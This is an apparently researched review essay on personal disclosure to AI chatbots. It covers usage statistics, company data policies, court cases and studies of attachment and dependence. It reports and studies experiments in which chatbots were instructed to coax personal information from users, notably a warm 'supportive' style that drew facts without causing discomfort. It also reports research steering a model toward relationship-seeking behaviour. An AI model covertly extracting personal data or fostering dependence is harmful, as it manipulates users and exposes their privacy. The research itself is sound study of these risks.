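The Claude figure for 2025 comes from an earlier Anthropic study of about 4.5 million conversations. According to the summary *Claude for Affective Use*, the figure included relationship advice, coaching, counselling and companionship, and romantic or sexual role play made up less than 0.1% of conversations. The later study counted requests for guidance, including questions about careers and money, so the two Claude figures do not show that emotional use doubled in a year. Careers and money together made up 37% of those requests, compared with 12% for relationships. Requests for relationship advice were therefore only about 0.7% of all conversations in the sample.

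The 11% for expressing should also be read with care. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, defines the category as expressing views or feelings to ChatGPT without seeking information or action, so it could include an opinion about a football match as well as grief.

These low figures conflict with a popular claim that therapy and companionship are now the main use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues trace the claim to a 2025 analysis of posts on Reddit, Quora and other sites, which they consider unrepresentative. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that corrected their spelling.

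The companies' samples also have gaps. The ChatGPT study left out people under 18, anyone who had not logged in, deleted conversations, and users who had refused to let OpenAI train its models on their messages. People who confide something painful have good reason to delete the conversation or refuse permission, so the study probably underestimates emotional use. Karnam and colleagues' donors had a higher rate, with 5.7% of conversations for mental health, but they were heavy users and the figure is a share of conversations instead of messages.

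Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection, but users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share is roughly 50 million a day. By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

The share of messages about health understates how many people ask about it. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, but that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about it each week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. Many health questions reveal nothing about the person asking, but 51% of the donors' health conversations contained personal data. Even if the rate among ordinary users is much lower, millions of people a day are telling ChatGPT something about themselves or their health.

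### Chatbots designed to collect personal information

Logs show what people disclose but not why, because users choose their own topics and chatbots adapt to them. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised experiment in which the chatbot's style varied. They assigned 502 adults, all of whom had used chatbots before, to one of 12 chatbots. These combined three language models with four styles:

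- an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to collect anything;
- a direct one that openly asked for personal information;
- a helpful one that answered the user's question before asking for personal information;
- a supportive one that also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judging the user and promised confidentiality.

Participants could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers at first told them only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot, but afterwards explained the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data. A language model that extracts facts from text counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories. Its labels agreed closely with those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand.

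The ordinary chatbot collected almost nothing from most people. The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The supportive chatbot collected significantly less than either, though significantly more than the ordinary one. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They shared their health conditions or income less often.

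The largest difference was thus between the three chatbots that asked for personal information and the ordinary chatbot, which rarely or never did so in about 85% of its conversations. The three asked about equally often, and more than 90% of the people who talked to them revealed some personal information. The experiment's clearest finding about users is that most people answer when a chatbot asks them about themselves, even if it gives them no particular reason to.

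Participants did not always answer truthfully. One gave a first name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons", and others would say only that they lived in a small city or in Europe. The researchers sampled people who said they had given false information, checked their answers against Prolific's records and could verify 40 cases. Of these, 33 came from people who had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot, four from the supportive chatbot's group and three from the ordinary chatbot's group. The totals for the direct and helpful chatbots therefore include more invented facts, so their lead in true information was probably smaller than their lead in the totals.

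False details also matter for the studies of logs, which cannot identify them. But most of the chatbots in those studies were not trying to collect information, and lying was rare among people who talked to the ordinary chatbot. False details are therefore probably a smaller problem in the logs than names of fictional characters.

### Why the supportive chatbot seemed safe

People who talked to the direct chatbot or the helpful one were more likely to say that it had asked for too much, and they rated the risk to their privacy higher. Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the helpful one. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one of them said. The sense of risk led some to lie, but many disclosed personal information anyway.

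Nobody reported discomfort with the supportive chatbot. Participants trusted it as much as the ordinary one and found its questions just as relevant, even though it gathered far more information about them. One said its polite and kind manner "gave me some reassurance, so I didn't really mind."

Zhan and colleagues attribute this mainly to empathy and reciprocity, but the conversations suggest that the relevance of the questions mattered at least as much. The supportive chatbot asked about the problem the participant had raised. By contrast, when one participant told a helpful chatbot about awkward relations with colleagues, it asked what had happened and then for their name and age, though the participant had expected questions about their skills. A question that fits the conversation looks like part of the help, so people have little reason to wonder who wants the answer.

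Sympathy could explain why people felt comfortable, but the supportive chatbot also promised confidentiality and did not judge, which address the fear of being judged rather than the wish to be understood. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone in the supportive group received all of these features together. The chatbot's stories about other people's experiences may even have made the supportive style less effective. A few participants found them inauthentic or unnecessary, and one objected that the chatbot did not need the information because "You're just an AI".

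The most informative comparison is between the supportive and helpful chatbots. Both answered the user's question and then asked for personal information, but only the supportive one added warmth. It collected less information, the opposite of what we would expect if feeling understood makes people say more. Perhaps its questions stayed closer to the user's problem and so drew out fewer separate facts about age and nationality. Warmth might also have made disclosures deeper but not more numerous. A count of facts would largely miss this, because it treats a long account of a troubled marriage much like the name of a country.

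The researchers also tried a plain form that invited people to share personal details before the conversation in return for a more personal experience. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on it. Neither the form nor the chatbots had a human listener, so freedom from human judgment cannot explain why the chatbots collected so much more. Conversation must have added something, perhaps the social habit of answering a question or the fact that a chatbot had already started to help. But the form was openly optional and came before people had seen what they would get in return, whereas ignoring a question in a conversation takes some effort. The comparison would have been fairer if the form had asked the same questions at the same points as the chatbot.

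### Warmth, memory and fluency

Other studies generally suggest that a humanlike manner increases disclosure. In their review of earlier research, Wang and colleagues conclude that humanlike cues and empathetic replies can increase it even among people who care about their privacy. That agrees with Moon's finding from 2000 that people confided more in a computer that had disclosed something first. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the supportive chatbot also clearly drew more disclosure than the ordinary one, but their results suggest caution about how much of the effect comes from warmth. A warm chatbot often asks more questions too, and an experimenter who doesn't hold the number of questions constant may mistake their effect for that of warmth.

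Chatbot memory had no clear effect on disclosure in *Tailored to you*. Memory could reduce what people need to say, since they don't have to mention an illness again if the chatbot has already stored it. Users would then look more reserved in a count of new disclosures, even as the company's record of them grew.

Neither experiment varied fluency alone. Zhan and colleagues came closest by using models of different sizes from the same family. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) collected significantly more personal information than the version with 8 billion, and its conversations were more natural. When a participant claimed to dance with squirrels, the larger model replied with facts about squirrels and asked who else shared this life, whereas the smaller model tended to acknowledge a remark and move to a standard question.

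But the larger model also gave better advice and often asked several questions at once, and participants were more likely to say that it asked for too much information. The increase could therefore have come from its fluency, its competence or the number of its questions. A third model, Mistral 7B, collected the least information because it tended to stop following its instructions and stop asking questions after the first few exchanges.

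The release of GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of fluency on disclosure either. The donors in Karnam and colleagues' study began to disclose more after it, but the new model was more capable as well as more fluent, and it came with a voice mode. People treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken exchanges, compared with 14% of the others. People who wanted company may have chosen to speak, or speaking may have made ChatGPT seem more like a companion.

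### Usefulness, judgement and feeling understood

People probably give chatbots most of this personal information because it helps them get a useful answer. Someone who wants a covering letter has to supply a work history, and someone who asks about a drug will get a better answer if they mention the other drugs they take. This explains the high rate of disclosure in job searches and emails, where people have little to confess and no special need for sympathy. It also fits the finding that about three-quarters of the exchanges containing personal data came from people who wanted advice or help with a task.

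Adding details to a question is useful only if the program can take them into account, so people who add them to get a better answer are assuming that it has some understanding. That assumption is usually right for an LLM, unlike for ELIZA, so people can disclose more to an LLM because they think it understands more, without any ELIZA effect.

Usefulness is a weaker explanation for why people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a person. In a survey for DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of chatbot users said they did this, as did 56% of those the company classed as AI enthusiasts. DuckDuckGo sells privacy services and offers its own chatbot, so it benefits from alarming results, and people may misremember what they told whom. Still, the answers fit Gale Lucas's experiment, in which people were less afraid to disclose when they thought only a computer was listening.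 Mireshghallah and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found as much self-disclosure in conversations with chatbots as between people, and suggest anonymity and a lack of judgement as the likely reasons.

Some people may confide only in a chatbot because they have nobody else to tell, not because they are ashamed to tell a person. Anthropic found that some users said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. They might have been just as frank with a doctor. Only 22% of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned another source of support, although many of the others may have had one and not mentioned it.

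The evidence that feeling understood makes people disclose more is the weakest of any proposed cause. If people had disclosed personal data only as often when using ChatGPT as a companion as when using it as an advisor or assistant, the donated histories would have contained about a tenth fewer exchanges with personal data. Companionship might therefore account for roughly a tenth of these exchanges, though some of that must come from the topics people discuss with a companion. Feeling understood could also encourage people to disclose when they ask for advice, which this estimate would miss.

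Sympathy may have more influence on the disclosures that matter most to people, which simple counts don't separate from the rest. A user who has typed one painful sentence may well decide whether to continue based on the chatbot's reply. Zhan and colleagues' supportive chatbot did not collect the most facts, but people lied to it less than to the other chatbots that asked for personal information, and none of its users reported feeling uncomfortable. Sympathy may do less to get people talking than to keep them from becoming wary once they have started.

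## 2023–2026: where the disclosures go

Suppose someone with a free ChatGPT account types, "I've started drinking again and my husband doesn't know." OpenAI now has a copy of the message, which its policies allow it to use in several ways, even though the user sees only a sympathetic reply and the exchange seems private.

Privacy policies are the main public source on what chatbot companies do with conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 policies and help pages from six US companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents, and nearly every company's main policy left out practices that a secondary page disclosed. Even a complete policy would not show how often a company does what the policy allows.

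### Storage and deletion

OpenAI keeps the message for as long as the user leaves it in the account. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, the company removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. It may keep the conversation longer for security or legal reasons, such as a subpoena. If the user allowed OpenAI to train models on their conversations, deletion does not remove a copy that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

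King and colleagues found that the general rules differed widely between companies in 2025:

| Company | How long it kept conversations | Trained on them by default |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | indefinitely | yes, according to a notice in the chatbot |
| Anthropic | 30 days if the user refused training, otherwise five years | yes, from September 2025 |
| Google | 18 months, unless the user chose another period | yes |
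| Meta | as long as it needed them | yes |
| Microsoft | for a limited period | yes |
| OpenAI | until the user deleted them | yes |

These rules had exceptions. Google disconnected conversations that human reviewers had seen from the user's account, then kept them for three years. All six companies appeared to keep some conversations indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

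### Who may read it

OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger and passes some of them to human reviewers, according to *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). Reviewers report a user to the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI declined to say how many users it had reported. One user it reported was a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to murder his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges based on his messages to her and to ChatGPT.

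OpenAI has also faced criticism for reporting too little. It banned the account of the alleged perpetrator of a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not report the conversations to the Canadian authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company has said it will be more active in alerting the authorities. Therapists may also break confidentiality when a patient threatens somebody, but the message about drinking would hardly count as such a threat.

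People also read conversations to improve the models. OpenAI states that it may send selected portions to service providers for labelling and safety work, under a duty of confidentiality. In 2025 Google warned Gemini users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers who reviewed conversations for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one user from the material.

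The number of conversations that reviewers read is in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. So far this is only an allegation. When people do review conversations, as with the earlier computer surveys, nobody is listening while the user types, but someone reads the words later.

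### Training and memory

A company that trains a model on a user's message uses the message to adjust the model's parameters. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, even though they don't store them as readable files. The company also can't easily remove one person's contribution from a finished model, so a user who deletes the conversation after training may be too late to keep the message out of the model.

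All six companies in King and colleagues' analysis appeared to train on consumers' conversations by default. Anthropic had been the exception, using them only with the user's explicit agreement, until it announced in August 2025 that users would have to opt out. OpenAI still trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Business customers generally get the opposite default. OpenAI excludes their data unless they opt in, so business data has more protection by default than the private worries people type into personal accounts.

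Of the six companies, only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and sensitive personal data from conversations before training. The others may do this without saying so in their policies. Four of the six appeared to train on conversations with users under 18.

ChatGPT's memory feature can store details about a user from one conversation and use them in later ones, and King and colleagues found it on by default in 2025. ChatGPT could also use these details to write the queries it sent to outside search companies. A question about restaurants might produce a search for places that serve no alcohol, which would give another company a hint of the confession. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists deleting conversations and deleting saved memories as separate choices, so a user who wants the fact removed may need to do both.

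### Advertising

OpenAI now shows advertisements to people on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. If personalisation is on, it chooses them using past conversations as well as the current one. In Europe it asks for consent first. Users there who decline still see advertisements based on the current conversation and a few other details, such as location and time of day, unless they choose a free version with no advertisements and tighter usage limits.

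OpenAI states that it never sells users' data to advertisers or shows them users' conversations. OpenAI itself matches advertisements to the topic of a conversation, and it gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Advertisers may also tell OpenAI what a user has bought from them. When a user clicks on an advertisement, their arrival at the advertiser's website may reveal something about what they were discussing.

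OpenAI's announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, ruled out advertisements near sensitive topics such as health and mental health. The message about drinking should therefore have no advertisement below it. The rule covers where advertisements appear, not which past conversations influence them.

These terms are recent and keep changing. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI had expanded its US policy to allow sharing limited personal data with marketing partners, who help OpenAI advertise its own products elsewhere. The next day, ConductAtlas recorded a new statement that OpenAI does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. Someone who confided in ChatGPT in 2023 could not have known about either change.

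### Leaks

Tran and colleagues describe two cases in which conversations became public without any decision by a court or a reviewer. In December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot exposed over 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025 researchers found that Google Search was listing ChatGPT conversations, some containing passport numbers, medical records and employment histories.

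In the second case, ChatGPT conversations became public without a break-in. Users could share a conversation by creating a link to it, and search engines could index some of the shared pages, so a person who meant to send a conversation to one friend could end up publishing it. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon's Nova chatbot also made shared conversations available to search engines, though without the user's name.

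Research datasets can also expose personal information. ShareGPT, an open dataset of ChatGPT conversations used in earlier privacy studies, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details. In terms of contextual integrity, information in all these cases reached recipients its sender had not chosen, though the ChatGPT and ShareGPT conversations became public through a sharing feature.

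### Courts and police

A lawsuit can override a company's deletion rules. The New York Times and other copyright owners sued OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. On 13 May 2025 the court ordered the company to preserve chat records, as The Nation (2025) reported. The order covered conversations that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, including those that users, who had no part in the dispute, had asked it to delete.

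The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of ChatGPT logs, including users' messages and the replies. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, explains that the magistrate judge found the logs relevant and the request proportionate. The judge thought that removing identifying details and restricting access by court order sufficiently reduced the privacy concerns. A district judge upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

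The same magistrate judge refused OpenAI's request for records of the newspaper's own use of AI. She thought they were not relevant to the central issue, and estimated that checking more than 80,000 entries for legally protected material would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. The facts of the two decisions differed, but both show that under the ordinary rules for evidence, a court weighs relevance and cost as well as privacy, and intimate conversations have no automatic exemption.

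Police and opponents in lawsuits more often want one person's conversations. Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 US court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies, over four times as many as a year earlier. Both figures are tiny compared with the number of users, but investigators do not have to present in court everything they collect, and they can often read conversations on a person's phone without asking the company.

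A student in Missouri let police search his phone after someone damaged 17 cars in a campus car park. They found that he had asked ChatGPT that night, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty. The lawyer Michael Price told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people consent to such searches, although they generally have the right to refuse unless the police have a warrant.

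In another case, a teenage boy sued several social media companies, claiming that their apps had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his conversations with ChatGPT, including one in which he tried to make sense of a remark by his father, and put them in court filings. His claim had made his mental health an issue in the case, so the companies could use the conversations as evidence, even though he might have regarded them as support. His lawyers later said that the logs had "no bearing" on the outcome.

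### Whether a conversation can be privileged

Legal privilege lets people keep certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York considered whether it covers conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. His lawyers argued that he had created the documents to discuss with counsel and had later done so.

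Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them. He gave three reasons why lawyer–client privilege did not apply:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer.
- They were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
- Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice. Because his lawyers had not told him to use it, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any, and not whether he later shared the results with them.

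The judge also ruled that a separate protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Heppner had also given up the privilege over anything his lawyers told him that he typed into the chatbot. A jury convicted Heppner in May.

Part of the second reason looks doubtful. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's February 2025 policy. According to King and colleagues, the company at that time trained on users' conversations only if they had opted in. But Anthropic had the right to disclose conversations in connection with disputes whether or not it trained on them, so correcting this point might not have changed the result.

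Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that it threatens people's ability to get help with legal problems from AI tools. They think that under the ruling, a defendant who used an AI translator would not keep the privilege. The objection has some force, because a translator can help a client speak to a lawyer without replacing the lawyer. Rakoff did allow that Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed the client to use it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he also left open what would happen with a non-public tool or a provider with a different privacy policy.

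A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. The litigant in *Warner* had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to help with a civil lawsuit. That difference may explain much of the disagreement, since a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's preparation themselves.

Neither ruling was about someone who used a chatbot as a therapist. But Rakoff quoted an essay by Ira Robbins, *Against an AI Privilege*, which argues that all recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship". For a lawyer, that means a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and faces discipline for breaking them. On this reasoning, feeling deeply understood by a chatbot does not make what a user tells it privileged.

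In 2025 Altman wrote that conversations with AI should have the same level of protection as those with doctors and lawyers, because people increasingly bring the same sensitive questions to chatbots. Unlike Robbins, who focuses on who is being trusted, he bases his argument on what the user needs. Both considerations matter, because privilege can hide evidence of a crime or prevent a defendant from testing a claim. Society accepts these drawbacks for lawyers partly because lawyers have enforceable duties.

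OpenAI also has an interest in the proposal, since people may use ChatGPT more if they trust it. A privilege would keep some conversations out of court, but would not by itself prevent the company from training on them or using them to choose advertisements.

### What users expect

In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, which shows that people do not treat them as public. Respondents considered them more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than texts and phone calls. Asked on a scale from 0 to 100 whether their conversations would stay private, they answered 40 on average, which is slightly doubtful.

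Opinions varied widely around the average. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of respondents would have been above the midpoint, leaning towards believing that their conversations would stay private. However, "private" could mean anything from safe against hackers to unseen by anyone at OpenAI.

The survey also asked what people would let a chatbot use in return for a benefit. In the table, 50 is neutral and higher numbers mean people were more willing.

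| Information | For more personalised replies | For a subscription worth $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Past chatbot conversations | 63 | 61 |
| Search history | 35 | 37 |
| Information and apps on their device | 21 | 27 |
| Email | 17 | 25 |

People were most willing to let a chatbot use their past conversations with it, even though they considered these more sensitive than email. This is probably because the chatbot already had the conversations. Using them to improve its replies keeps the information in the setting where people shared it, while reading their email brings in information from elsewhere.

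Respondents objected much more to passing conversations on. In scenarios where someone shared their ChatGPT history, the average appropriateness rating was 38 out of 100. Asking for consent in advance, rather than collecting the data without telling people, raised the rating by about four points. Removing identifying details raised it by two, and making the conversations anonymous raised it by just over one. Even with all three safeguards, the predicted rating for a hospital that wanted to improve AI services was only 41. These respondents seem to have minded the sharing itself, whereas the court in the copyright case treated anonymity as an important protection.

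There is less evidence that users expect the confidentiality of therapy. The clearest is still from Kwesi and colleagues' 21 interviews, in which some people assumed they had it. Wang and colleagues warn that users may make this mistake, citing earlier research. Lawyers whose clients' conversations ended up in court describe a similar expectation of privacy, but they are speaking for their clients. Some users do make this mistake, but nobody has shown how common it is.

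### What the words give away

Even users who understand where their messages go may misjudge how much those messages reveal. The message at the start of this section states that the writer has begun drinking and that the husband does not know. A reader can be fairly certain that the writer is married, and can infer with less confidence that the writer had stopped drinking before, regards it as a problem, and is a woman. Later messages can strengthen or weaken these less certain inferences.

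LLMs are good at inferring personal details that users don't state, because training teaches them which details tend to occur together. A mention of a night shift and a patient suggests a hospital job, and a question about school holidays suggests a child at home. People can make the same guesses, but a model can make them across millions of conversations at little cost and combine remarks that a user made months apart.

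Wang and colleagues distinguish disclosure, what a person communicates, from exposure, what a system can recover from it. In their simulated conversations about mental health, when GPT guessed a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. In total, 45% of the conversations exposed all six of the facts that the researchers considered most sensitive.

Exposure weakens several of the protections described above. Even with names removed, someone who knows the user may recognize them from their story. King and colleagues also point out that context can make a fact more revealing. A medical record might show that somebody has HIV, while a conversation might add that they caught it by injecting drugs. OpenAI says it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics, but a court's expert, or anyone else who obtains the text, could still draw such inferences.

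### A knowing trade

Companies and courts often treat users as having accepted all this. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued a user's privacy claims should fail because she had agreed to its terms, which state that it may disclose users' prompts to third parties. Rakoff reasoned similarly when he held that Anthropic's policy put Heppner on notice.

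A privacy notice is poor evidence of what a person knew, though it may settle a legal question. King and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely read privacy policies, often misunderstand them, and would need hundreds of hours to read every policy that applies to them. Someone who clicked "agree" in 2023 also did not agree to the memory feature or advertising system OpenAI introduced later.

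A better argument for the trade is that many users are already suspicious. Tran and colleagues' respondents had doubts, and WildChat's users knew others would see their conversations, but people in both groups still raised sensitive subjects. The risk to any one person also appears small. A user who knew that OpenAI had disclosed data from about 80 accounts in six months, out of hundreds of millions, might reasonably decide useful advice was worth the risk.

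That reasoning works best for ordinary requests. Someone who includes a work history in a request for a covering letter knows what they are sharing and gets a letter in return, and few would take the information back after reading the policy. The reasoning works less well for people with an unusual amount to lose, such as those in a custody dispute or under investigation, because a court is far more likely to read their conversations than the average user's. If the writer of the message about drinking later divorces, for example, the husband's lawyer may ask for it. People in these situations also have good reasons to want somebody to talk to.

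People can also be suspicious in general without knowing the particular risk. A person may expect OpenAI to use their conversations for advertising but never consider that an opponent in a lawsuit could quote them. To measure over-disclosure, researchers could briefly and accurately tell half of a group of users who may obtain their messages, then compare what the two halves tell the chatbot about the same problem. Similar messages from both halves would suggest that users knowingly accept the risk, while the informed half leaving out details such as their drinking would suggest over-disclosure.

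## 2023–2026: attachment and dependence

Dependence on a chatbot means relying on it in a way that is hard to reduce or that displaces other sources of support. Someone who tells a chatbot about a drinking problem, for example, may come back the next night and eventually stop telling anyone else. A translator who works with ChatGPT for six hours a day but doesn't miss it on holiday is a heavy user without being dependent. Dependence also differs from attachment, which is an emotional bond that makes separation painful. People have such bonds with friends and pets and are usually better off for them. Whether a chatbot harms someone is a separate question that depends on effects such as loneliness, lost sleep or neglected friendships.

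### Asking people whether they are dependent

Researchers mostly measure dependence by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reworded five statements from a scale about emotional dependence on other people to refer to a chatbot, including "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". They measured problematic use with 11 more statements, such as "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success". The second list is closer to the usual idea of addiction because it also covers lost sleep, neglected tasks and lying to others about one's use.

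These scales may not capture what people mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults who described themselves as dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the statements in existing scales. The scales are based on research about addiction and unhappy relationships, so they could easily miss a student who no longer starts an essay without help. The young adults may instead have exaggerated their dependence.

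*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) lists "I share details about my private life with it" as a sign of dependence. People who confide more therefore score higher on the scale by definition, so a correlation between confiding and these scores would be little evidence that confiding leads to dependence.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies do not establish attachment in the full psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

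### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies together in March 2025. In the larger one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as users asking for support or ChatGPT calling them by pet names. The researchers compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

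Time spent with a chatbot is a poor guide to attachment, since even most power users rarely had emotional conversations. Among about 6,000 of them, the typical user showed most signs of emotional engagement in less than 1% of conversations or not at all. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

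The researchers also followed power users over time. Most showed signs of emotion at a steady or declining rate, while a small group showed them increasingly often. If ordinary use generally led to dependence, more users would probably have shown an increase. The study can't determine what caused the change in the small group, because a person's conversations may become more emotional in response to ChatGPT or to something else in their life, such as a divorce.

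### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The other study was a randomised trial in which Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, which they had instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". They also gave some people a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, gave others an impersonal one, such as budgeting, and let the rest choose their own. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial.

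The table shows differences in final scores, adjusted for scores near the start. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4, socialising with people from 0 to 5, and dependence from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice compared with text | −0.04 | no clear difference | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice compared with text | −0.03 | no clear difference | −0.11 |
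| Personal topics compared with free choice | +0.03 | no clear difference | −0.06 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

All of these differences are very small. Dependence also started low, averaging 1.45 after the first week, and people used ChatGPT for an average of only about five minutes a day.

News reports of a link between heavy use and loneliness rely on the last row, which is the weakest evidence of cause and effect. The researchers set only a minimum time for talking, so lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. The other rows compare randomly assigned groups, but the analysis adjusted for daily use, which the assignment had changed. People assigned the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, and people assigned text for 4.4. The adjustment therefore compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, which could make text look worse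 than it is.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

The two studies had opposite results for voice. In ordinary use, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. When researchers assigned people to speak or type, the typed conversations were more emotional and included more disclosure. So people who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice, which makes it less likely that speaking caused the companionship Karnam and colleagues found in spoken exchanges. Typing may also have encouraged disclosure because nobody nearby could overhear.

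*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found a larger change in whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After a month of assigned personal topics, preference for a human had fallen by 10.3% and preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Among people who chose their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Impersonal topics had almost no effect. Because the researchers assigned the topics, this is good evidence that personal conversations changed people's stated preferences, though not that people stopped talking to friends.

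Personal topics thus made people more inclined to take their problems to an AI, even though they scored lower on dependence than people who chose their own topics. The dependence scale measures craving and distress, so a person who calmly prefers talking to ChatGPT over talking to a sister would score low, although ChatGPT may be taking the sister's place.

### A model that seeks a relationship

Fang and colleagues changed ChatGPT's manner with written instructions, which give little control over the strength of the effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used a more precise method. Internally, an LLM represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion,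 claims to have had personal experiences, and gradual self-disclosure. Adding the pattern to the model's internal numbers increased this behaviour, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, from −1 (most distant) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). In a preliminary test with 297 people, relationship-seeking increased steadily along this scale, while the text remained about equally coherent. Differences between the versions are therefore unlikely to come from grammar or relevance.

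In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the UK population, talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK politics, and gave some a model that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table shows average differences on scales from 0 to 100. The middle column compares the versions above 0 with those below 0, not with the unaltered model.

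| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than distant model | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by and connected to the model | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

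Relationship-seeking made people feel much better understood but only slightly more comfortable disclosing. Emotional topics had the opposite pattern. If people confide mainly because they feel understood, the model with the greater effect on feeling understood should also have had the greater effect on comfort. However, comfort was already high in every group, averaging 68, so it had less room to rise. Comfort ratings also do not show what people actually disclosed.

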